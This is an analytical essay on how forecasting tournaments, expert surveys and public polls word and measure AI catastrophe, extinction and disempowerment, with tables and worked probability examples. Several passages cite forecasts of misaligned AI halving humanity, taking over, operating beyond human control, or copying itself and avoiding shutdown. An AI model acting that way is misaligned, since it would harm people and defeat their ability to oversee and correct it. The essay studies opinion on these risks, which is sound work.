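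The groups almost agreed on the third outcome, which included misaligned AI halving the population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misaligned AI, accidents or misuse. This question changed both the outcome and the time horizon, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the near-agreement. Other answers suggest that the horizon mattered a great deal. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects this in 2450 can be fairly relaxed about the years up to 2100 and still worry about the next thousand years.

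Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

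Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, similarly concludes that differences in definition explain some of the disagreement about when general AI will arrive, but that plenty remains among people who use the same definition and look at the same data.

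### Slow and rapid progress

For its 2026 study, the Institute questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10. It kept the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, with the people alive at the start of a five-year period as the baseline. This time it asked for conditional forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median chances of an AI-caused catastrophe were:

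| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

Someone who thought rapid progress 30% likely and slow progress 70% likely would get an overall figure of 4.4% for 2100. The difference between the rows may not be due to speed alone. A forecaster may also think that governments in a world with rapid progress would have chosen not to regulate, and the 10% would then include the effect of that choice.

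The definition specifies how many people must die but is less clear about how to determine the cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some forecasters gave AI a higher share because they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. Others treated the dangers from other sources as large and separate. If two countries let AI systems choose their targets and a tenth of humanity dies, a referee could easily count the deaths but still struggle to decide whether AI caused the war.

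The Institute also asked about a much smaller "harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The death threshold is close to the one in Californian law, but the financial threshold is a hundred times higher. The median expert gave the harm event a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were therefore more pessimistic than experts about smaller harms.

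A separate question measured political damage by how many of the ten largest economies are authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Two are now, China and Russia. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the top ten will be by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This measure includes a danger that a death count misses, but the change doesn't have to last, so a country that became authoritarian in 2039 and recovered in 2045 would count.

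### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe than a tenth of humanity. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI, including false information, cyberattacks and unemployment, in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030.

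Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Assuming organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

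These figures are much higher than the other studies' forecasts for 2030, and the financial threshold is one likely reason. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion within five years even if no one died. AI is behind only some of this crime, but the financial threshold is still much easier to reach than a million deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and gave the full definition further down.

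Saeri and colleagues acknowledge problems with their scale. Experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered, and the thresholds may not be equally bad. The researchers suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They call 10% a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk above or below it. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start above $100 billion.

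Readers might be tempted to combine the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85,

or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the event could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The results imply only that the experts' average for at least one catastrophe should be no lower than 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk.

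### Three cases that a death count can miss

The table applies the definitions to three of the test cases, assuming that AI causes each outcome and that the deaths in Near-extinction happen within five years.

| Definition | Near-extinction | Lasting tyranny | Comfortable dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| 2022 tournament: extinction | No | No | No |
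| Rosenberg and colleagues: existential catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: wider outcomes over 1,000 years | Yes, if misaligned AI caused it | Only if well-being falls below 4 out of 10 | No |
| 2026 panel: catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| 2026 panel: harm event | Yes | Only if the takeover kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Only if the change kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage |
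| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophic harm | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

In the near-extinction scenario, 8 million people survive, well above the tournament's limits of 5,000 for extinction and 1 million for unrecoverable collapse. Their economic output would almost certainly fall below $1 trillion a year, since staying above it would take $125,000 per survivor. But their descendants rebuild within thousands of years, so the collapse is far too short to count as unrecoverable.

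The permanent tyranny doesn't count as an "existential catastrophe" under the one definition here that uses that name. If output fell below the definition's $1 trillion threshold, each of the 8 billion subjects would have less than $125 a year, which is hard to square with a healthy population. The exclusion of such outcomes affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their estimate after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". Anyone who saw only the new figure would think this participant had become less worried about AI, when the drop partly reflected a change in which bad outcome they expected.

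Only Saeri and colleagues clearly include the tyranny, and they describe it in words instead of a number. Their experts had to judge what "authoritarian lock-in" meant, and whether the people in Comfortable dependence had suffered damage to their democratic norms or had only stopped using them. The question about when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world comes closest to describing Comfortable dependence. To answer it, though, a referee would have to decide whether AI had as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that not all participants would consider this outcome bad.

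### Whether forecasters know anything special

A forecast can be poorly founded even when the question is well defined. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on forecasts of AI extinction at all. They republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote in a preface that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

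They argue that a probability can persuade a sceptic if it comes from similar past events or from a reliable theory. Scientists can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and some physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI extinction has no similar past events or reliable theory to draw on, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller.

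Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at participants' written reasons. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but conclude that the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". In their view, a government that restricts what people can do with AI has to justify this to the people affected, and can't do so with a guess.

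Gunitsky objected that nobody can know the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record can't show whose guess to trust, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows the same but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

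This result depends on the set-up. Events with a probability below 1% make up only a hundredth of the questions, so their effect is hard to detect among the ordinary ones. A researcher could instead ask only about rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, probably none will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to raise serious doubts about this forecaster. But they would test a general habit of exaggerating small risks, and someone without that habit could still be badly wrong about AI.

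The Forecasting Research Institute scored tournament participants on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups evidently had some skill at short-run forecasting, but their similar scores give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

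Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups gave higher extinction forecasts when they assumed general AI by 2070, so faster progress is some reason to think their original figures were too low, though it doesn't help answer the harder question of what such AI would do.

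Another reply is that even rough numbers are useful. "Unlikely" can mean 20% to one person and one in a million to another, and two officials who both use the word may not notice that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their preface, they call quantified forecasting good in general, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel, which he thinks is extremely valuable. They object to quoting extinction probabilities to policymakers as if a tested method had produced them. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why the public might assume that one had. Most probabilities people encounter, such as the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure. An exact threshold such as 5,000 survivors could add to the impression that somebody has calculated the answer.

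The objection is strongest for extinction and weaker for smaller harms, which resemble things that have already happened. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses, which people can at least observe.

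The 2026 panel's harm event can serve the same purpose. Experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and thought that, if it happened, there was an even chance it would do so by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough forecast of 31% by 2035. Whether or not this one event happens would be weak evidence about the experts' skill, but with a few dozen such questions, researchers could start to see whether experts exaggerate or underestimate the dangers of AI.

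## Loose wording in surveys of the public, officials and political scientists

The Forecasting Research Institute could give its participants a definition of extinction that included the maximum number of survivors. A pollster who asks a thousand people about the economy, the president and AI has room for about one sentence on existential risk. That sentence usually contains a phrase most people feel they understand, such as "destroy humanity", and respondents decide for themselves exactly what it means.

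### "Global catastrophic event"

People who hear this phrase have to decide how many deaths it requires, where they must occur, and whether the world can recover. Some would count 10 million deaths across several continents. Others might require something closer to One in ten, the pandemic that kills 800 million, and a few would keep the phrase for disasters from which civilisation never recovers, which excludes both One in ten and Near-extinction. "Global" is also unclear, since a nuclear war between two neighbouring countries might kill 100 million people without a bomb falling anywhere else. And a catastrophe need not kill anyone, so Lasting tyranny could count.

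In a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in 2019, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried to specify how large a risk's impact had to be. Their *Topline questionnaire* defines a "global risk" as an uncertain event or condition that could have "a significant negative impact for at least 10 percent of the world's population". One of the 15 risks was AI that "causes widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". Each respondent saw a random selection of the risks, and 573 saw the one about AI. They estimated how likely it was to happen within ten years, on a seven-step scale from under 5% to over 95%, and then rated its impact from minimal to catastrophic.

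About 28% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought it at least 60% likely that AI would have a significant negative impact on at least a tenth of humanity. Using the midpoint of each answer range, we get an average of about 44% among those who gave an answer. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%. The tournament also set its threshold at a tenth of humanity, but it counted only deaths, while losing a job to AI could count as a significant negative impact in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

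Some respondents seem not to have kept the definition in mind. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how bad the AI harm would be if it happened, 22% answered "minimal" or "minor" and only 15% answered "catastrophic", although the harm was defined as affecting at least 10% of people worldwide. The follow-up question may have confused people, because it asked about the impact on "several countries or industries" and didn't repeat the 10% figure.

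### "Making humans obsolete"

A typewriter is obsolete because people have something better and no longer need it. Humans could become obsolete in at least three ways:

- Employers no longer need their work.
- Governments and companies no longer need their consent, as in gradual disempowerment.
- Machines take their place as a species.

Comfortable dependence fits the political meaning, and also fits the economic one if machines do the work too. Replacement fits the last meaning. Extinction may fit none of them, because people can die out without anything taking over from them.

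Writers use "obsolete" in very different ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has the word in its title but cites survey figures about "consequences as serious as human extinction". In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how concerned people were that "artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete". Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 30% were concerned, up from 21% a year earlier. In the same poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for people in general, so even within the economic meaning, figures vary widely depending on whose work the question is about.

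Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public about "making humans obsolete" in those words. But the national poll that The Pulse of NH reported, which ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran in October 2026, comes close to testing the three meanings separately. Besides the 62% who saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and the 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH gives 65% for the elimination of many jobs. A single question about obsolescence could therefore have produced a figure anywhere from a third to two-thirds, depending on which meaning people chose. (The item about decisions is an imperfect match, since people can lose confidence in their own judgement and still keep the vote.)

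Another poll asked about "AI dominating humans", which is closer to the political meaning. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports answers from 1,509 American adults. About 41% were extremely or very concerned, 28% were somewhat concerned and 25% were not at all concerned. The scale had three options for degrees of concern but only one for no concern, so anyone slightly worried was likely to be among the 69% who expressed some concern.

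### "Destroy humanity"

This could mean killing everyone, which fits Extinction, or ruining society but leaving survivors, which fits Near-extinction and perhaps Lasting tyranny. "Humanity" can also mean compassion and decency. A respondent who worries that chatbots are making people cold and lazy could honestly say that AI might destroy our humanity, and could be thinking of Comfortable dependence.

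Politico's September 2026 poll used this phrase. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three figures together and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams.

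Talking Points Memo and Common Dreams each used one meaning, but Blaze Media used both, writing of wiping out humanity in one place and "wiping out civilization" in another. A summary line in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes "about two-thirds" of respondents (63%) as warning of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer. The rest of the 63% thought the risk was greater.

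Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian report, gives the remaining answers: 15% saw an extremely small risk, 7% saw none and 15% couldn't say. If the translation is accurate, respondents had no option between "moderate" and "extremely small". Someone who put the chance at 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, might well have thought "extremely small" too dismissive and chosen "moderate". The 63% could therefore include many people who think AI is quite unlikely to destroy humanity.

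An earlier poll, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), had produced similar headlines. It surveyed 1,770 American adults from October 23 to 27, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported that most Americans thought AI "will destroy humanity one day", and its headline included a question about whether AI would "kill all humans". Believing that AI *will* destroy humanity is a much stronger view than seeing a moderate risk of it, so comparing this result with Politico's 63% doesn't show that public opinion had stayed much the same for a year. Only 17% of Politico's respondents thought that outcome almost certain.

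### "Threaten human survival"

A danger can threaten people's survival without killing them, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The phrase also doesn't specify how many people are in danger. It might mean everyone, as in Extinction and Near-extinction, or a large number, as when we say that a drought threatens human survival in part of a continent. The phrase covers One in ten only if it can mean a large number of people.

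Quinnipiac University's 73% figure combines the 38% of respondents who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". "Could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make the statement easier to accept. Someone who thinks AI will probably never kill anyone could still be somewhat concerned that it could potentially threaten people. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults, questioned from September 24 to 27.

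Respondents didn't all have the same cause in mind either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than the rogue AI in the news that month.

In 2023, YouGov used a narrower phrase, asking 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% together. The difference from Quinnipiac's 73% could come from the narrower outcome or from three years of progress and warnings, and we can't separate these explanations using the two polls alone.

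When a different YouGov poll replaced "AI" with "a technology", 41% were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone who worries about AI ending the human race should worry at least as much about technology in general. The lower figure may just reflect different dates and samples. AI Impacts similarly got higher answers when it asked about losing control of AI than when it asked about AI in general.

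### The readings and the test cases

| Phrase | Possible meaning | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic event | Hundreds of millions die | Extinction, Near-extinction, One in ten |
| Global catastrophic event | Civilisation never recovers | Extinction |
| Global catastrophic event | Very great harm of any kind across the world | Extinction, Near-extinction, One in ten, Lasting tyranny |
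| Making humans obsolete | Nobody needs human work | Comfortable dependence, if machines do the work |
| Making humans obsolete | People lose their political influence | Comfortable dependence |
| Making humans obsolete | Machines succeed humans as a species | Replacement |
| Destroy humanity | Kill everyone | Extinction |
| Destroy humanity | Ruin society | Extinction, Near-extinction, perhaps Lasting tyranny |
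| Threaten human survival | Put everyone in danger | Extinction, Near-extinction |
| Threaten human survival | Put very many people in danger | Extinction, Near-extinction, One in ten |

The AI accident that kills 60 people doesn't fit any of these phrases well, but it would fit the question CBS News asked. *Will AI harm humans?* describes the network's poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own "to harm people", and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others, but a single injury could satisfy either description.

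### "Concerned", "likely" and "moderate risk"

Even if everyone agreed on the outcome, the answer scales would measure different things. People normally call something likely if they think it has a better than even chance. Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much a person dwells on it. "Moderate risk" falls between likelihood and concern, because the probability that counts as moderate depends on the stakes. A 2% chance of rain is a low risk, but a 2% chance that an airliner will crash is an extremely high one.

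A woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell Politico that the risk is moderate. If another pollster asked whether extinction was likely, she would say no. She would be among the 73% and the 63%, but not among the 27% of registered voters in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) who said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

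| Poll | Sample | Outcome | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 adults | AI ends the human race | Concern | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likelihood | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI destroys humanity | Level of risk | 63% moderate or higher |
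| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | AI acts on its own to harm people | Worry | A majority |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Future AI threatens human survival | Concern | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | National sample of adults | Human extinction from the growth of AI | Level of risk | 33% high |

The magazine The Argument, which commissioned the poll Jain describes, also asked voters to name their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI. Of all voters, 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't name it, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name AI. So roughly two-thirds of those who named AI did not think it likely to cause extinction, and presumably cared about jobs, data centres or something else. Jain's headline goes too far in concluding that the 25% "don't care", since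 a voter with only two choices might have put AI third.

Journalists often report one survey measure as if it were another. The CBS News article describes people's worry that AI will cause harm, but the title of the accompanying video, Salvanto's *Most Americans think AI will harm humans*, presents that worry as a prediction.

The share of people who give no answer also affects the results. In Politico's poll, 15% couldn't say, while in Quinnipiac's about 2% gave no rating. Excluding these people raises Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% to about 74% each. The two polls measured different things, so the match is a coincidence, but a reader could easily have mistaken the original ten-point gap for a real difference in opinion.

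Matching figures can also mislead, because someone who remembers only that "73% of Americans are worried about AI" could be remembering any of four results. Quinnipiac's 73% came out ten days after The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

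The wording may also affect whether AI looks like a partisan issue. Interfax reports that 61% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a gap of nine points. In the October poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a "high risk" of extinction, a gap of 16 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious", a gap of 24 points. Those risks could include unemployment and pollution, on which the parties already disagree, so this gap may have little to do with human survival.

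A share of people is also different from a probability, though both are percentages. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public to suppose that machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and to choose the most likely overall effect on humanity. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, reports that 12% of respondents chose "extremely bad", with possible human extinction. It compares this with AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who gave such an outcome an average probability of 9%. If every researcher had given that outcome 9% and some better outcome 40%, none would have chosen "extremely bad" on the public's question.

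Some questions don't measure how likely people think extinction is. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55%, ahead of climate change with 34%. People who thought extinction almost impossible could still pick three causes.

### Officials and security practitioners

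Researchers have surveyed few politicians about AI, and have mostly asked them about nearer harms. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Both groups answered the same questions, rating 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, not including human extinction, mostly on five-point scales from a strong decrease to a strong increase.

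The closest item was war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more probable. That could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%. 53% expected AI to weaken American democracy, a much less severe outcome than lasting tyranny. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative or very negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Someone who expected more unemployment and someone who expected extinction could both have answered "very negative".

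Hatz and colleagues did offer percentages for one question, which asked officials how likely their local government was to face decisions on AI in the next few years. The options were 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Officials could evidently answer in percentages, but the scale had no 50% option.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked national security practitioners a more exact question. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) defines an AI-caused catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, the same number as Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper example. The death of one in ten people would meet that definition, but the AI accident would not. Of the 111 respondents, who included former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials, 40% put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more.

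In the same survey, 61% said that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This answer depends on people's tolerance for risk as well as their forecast, so someone who expects a 1% chance and would accept only 0.5% is counted in the 61%, while someone who expects 10% and would accept 20% is not. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought the probability had reached their limit but was below 5%.

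A third of respondents also expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes remarks from the launch event in which the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, attributed this minority view to respondents in general, describing them as "very confident" that it would happen. Another speaker at the event said that 70% of the biological and chemical weapons specialists thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons and that another 33% thought it would within two to three years, a total of 103%. The Institute's own summary gives 70% as the share who expected an increase within three years.

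The survey ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026, before the insiders' warnings in September. The Institute also received support from the Future of Life Institute, whose representative called the results a wake-up call for policymakers. That connection is a reason to read the survey's definition before the press release, though not to reject the figures.

### The missing survey of political scientists

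No published survey appears to ask political scientists or international relations scholars how likely an AI catastrophe is, or whether AI will make humans obsolete. The Teaching, Research, and International Policy project regularly polls international relations faculty and may have asked a related question. The security practitioners can't represent the discipline, because the Institute chose them for their policymaking experience.

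Political scientists have mostly studied other people's opinions of AI. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the public, as did Hoes and Gilardi, who tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. The University of Zurich describes Hoes and Gilardi's team as political scientists.

AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, many of whom had hardly thought about catastrophe before, but there is no comparable survey of political scientists. This limits what anyone can say about how the two professions differ. Political scientists might on average give a higher probability of extinction than AI researchers, or a much lower one. Publications show that the two professions often use "existential" for different things, but the people who publish on a subject may not be typical of their field.

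Putting AI Impacts' question to political scientists would help, but might not be enough. Scholars who study power could have a stricter idea than computer scientists of what "permanent and severe disempowerment" requires. If they gave lower probabilities, that could mean they were less worried about the same future or that they counted fewer outcomes as disempowerment.

### The case for loose wording

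Some of the most useful questions in polling are vague. The Yahoo/YouGov survey opens by asking whether things in the country are "generally headed in the right direction" or "off on the wrong track". It doesn't define "things", so a respondent could be thinking of petrol prices or abortion law. In October 2025, 31% chose the right direction and 59% the wrong track. If the 31% fell to 20% in a month, a politician would want to know why, even though the figures don't describe any particular problem.

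A short question about AI can serve the same purpose. In September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, despite the warnings. Readers can learn something from both results without knowing exactly what each respondent meant by harm.

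Pollsters can also put the same sentence to different groups. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that YouGov put this wording to 1,001 American voters that July, and a student association put it to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The organisers of a Harvard event also used it before and after the event, and of the 89 people who answered both times, 93% agreed before and 96% afterwards. The statement is about priorities, so people can agree with it however likely they think extinction is, but they need no training to understand it.

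A careful definition, however, takes time to read and may not work. Few telephone respondents would listen to an explanation of an economy that remains below $1 trillion for a million years. Zhang and Dafoe used a much simpler definition, and more than a fifth of their respondents still called a harm to a tenth of the world minimal or minor. Loose wording at least doesn't suggest to readers that every respondent had the same precise outcome in mind.

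The weak point of repeating a survey question is that people can come to understand the same words differently. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and much of that coverage was about extinction. Before September 2026, a man might have taken "destroy humanity" to mean mass unemployment and fake news, and called the risk significant. After hearing Evan Hubinger talk about the death of everyone, he might take the phrase literally and call the risk moderate. A pollster who repeated the question would record him as less worried, even if he had become more worried.

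## When two studies can be compared

Most comparisons are harder than those between repeats of a single question, because the two studies used different questions. An analyst can still learn something by checking seven features of the studies and working out how each mismatch is likely to affect the figures.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction, or extinction and disempowerment together | Use one figure as an upper or lower limit on the other |
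| Referent object | Humanity, or one country | Nothing, since the questions are about different things |
| Cause | Loss of control of AI, or AI in general | Use one figure as a limit on the other |
| Time horizon | By 2030, or by 2100 | Use one figure as a limit, or assume a yearly rate |
| Condition | Advanced AI assumed, or not | Multiply by the probability of the condition, if the same people gave it |
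| Answer format | A percentage, or a degree of concern | Usually nothing |
| Respondents | AI researchers, or people at a public talk | Compare similar subgroups, if the data allow it |

Different respondents are a problem only if the aim is to track opinion over time. If the aim is to find out whether two groups disagree, the respondents have to differ and the other six features should match.

### What follows from logic alone

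Some relations between probabilities hold whatever anyone believes about AI. Write *X* for extinction and *D* for permanent disempowerment. Every future that contains *X* also counts as "*X* or *D*", so

P(*X*) ≤ P(*X* or *D*) ≤ P(*X*) + P(*D*).

Someone who gives 3% to extinction and 10% to disempowerment must give between 10% and 13% to "extinction or disempowerment", depending on how much the two overlap. Likewise, a longer time horizon can't lower the probability of the same outcome.

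These limits can show that a disagreement is real even when the outcomes differ. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' median for the death of more than a tenth of humanity was 2.13%. Leaving aside an extinction that takes more than five years, extinction is the narrower outcome, yet the experts gave it the higher figure, so the difference in outcomes can't explain the gap. If the superforecasters had given 6%, the comparison would not have shown whether the groups disagreed, because two people with identical beliefs could have given those figures.

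If an outcome requires advanced AI to arrive before the deadline, its probability is the probability that such AI arrives in time multiplied by the conditional probability of the outcome given that it does. If the outcome could also happen without advanced AI, this product is only a lower limit, and the analyst has to add the probability that advanced AI doesn't arrive in time and the outcome happens anyway.

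Multiplying the probability of advanced AI by the risk if it arrives gives a valid overall risk for one person's beliefs, but not for a group's averages. In a group of two, one member might think advanced AI is 90% likely and the risk would be 2% if it arrived, for an overall risk of 1.8%. The other might think it is 20% likely and the risk would be 50%, for an overall risk of 10%. Their mean overall risk is 5.9%, but multiplying the mean of their first answers (55%) by the mean of their second (26%) gives 14.3%, more than twice as much. Anyone who combines a date for advanced AI from one survey with a conditional risk from another can make this mistake.

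The rules also assume consistent beliefs, but survey answers can be inconsistent. In 2023, for example, AI researchers gave a higher figure for the risk from loss of control than for the risk from AI in general, which includes it.

### One person, six questionnaires

All the numbers in this example are invented. Maria has firm views about what AI will do by 2100. She thinks that at most one of the first five outcomes below will happen:

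| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Maria's probability |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 2% |
| Permanent disempowerment without mass death | 8% |
| A disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, followed by recovery | 5% |
| A disaster that kills at least a million people but no more than a tenth | 20% |
| Economic obsolescence: machines do nearly all paid work, but people stay in charge | 35% |
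| None of these | 30% |

She also thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, that extinction and disempowerment would both require it, and that only a twentieth of the extinction risk falls before 2035. Six researchers each send her a question.

| Question | Calculation | Maria's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2035? | 2% ÷ 20 | 0.1% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 2% | 2% |
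| Will AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100? | 2% + 8% | 10% |
| The same, assuming that advanced AI arrives by 2100? | 10% ÷ 0.8 | 12.5% |
| Will AI cause a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2100? | 2% + 5% + 20% | 27% |
| Will AI make humans obsolete by 2100? | 8% + 35% | 43% |

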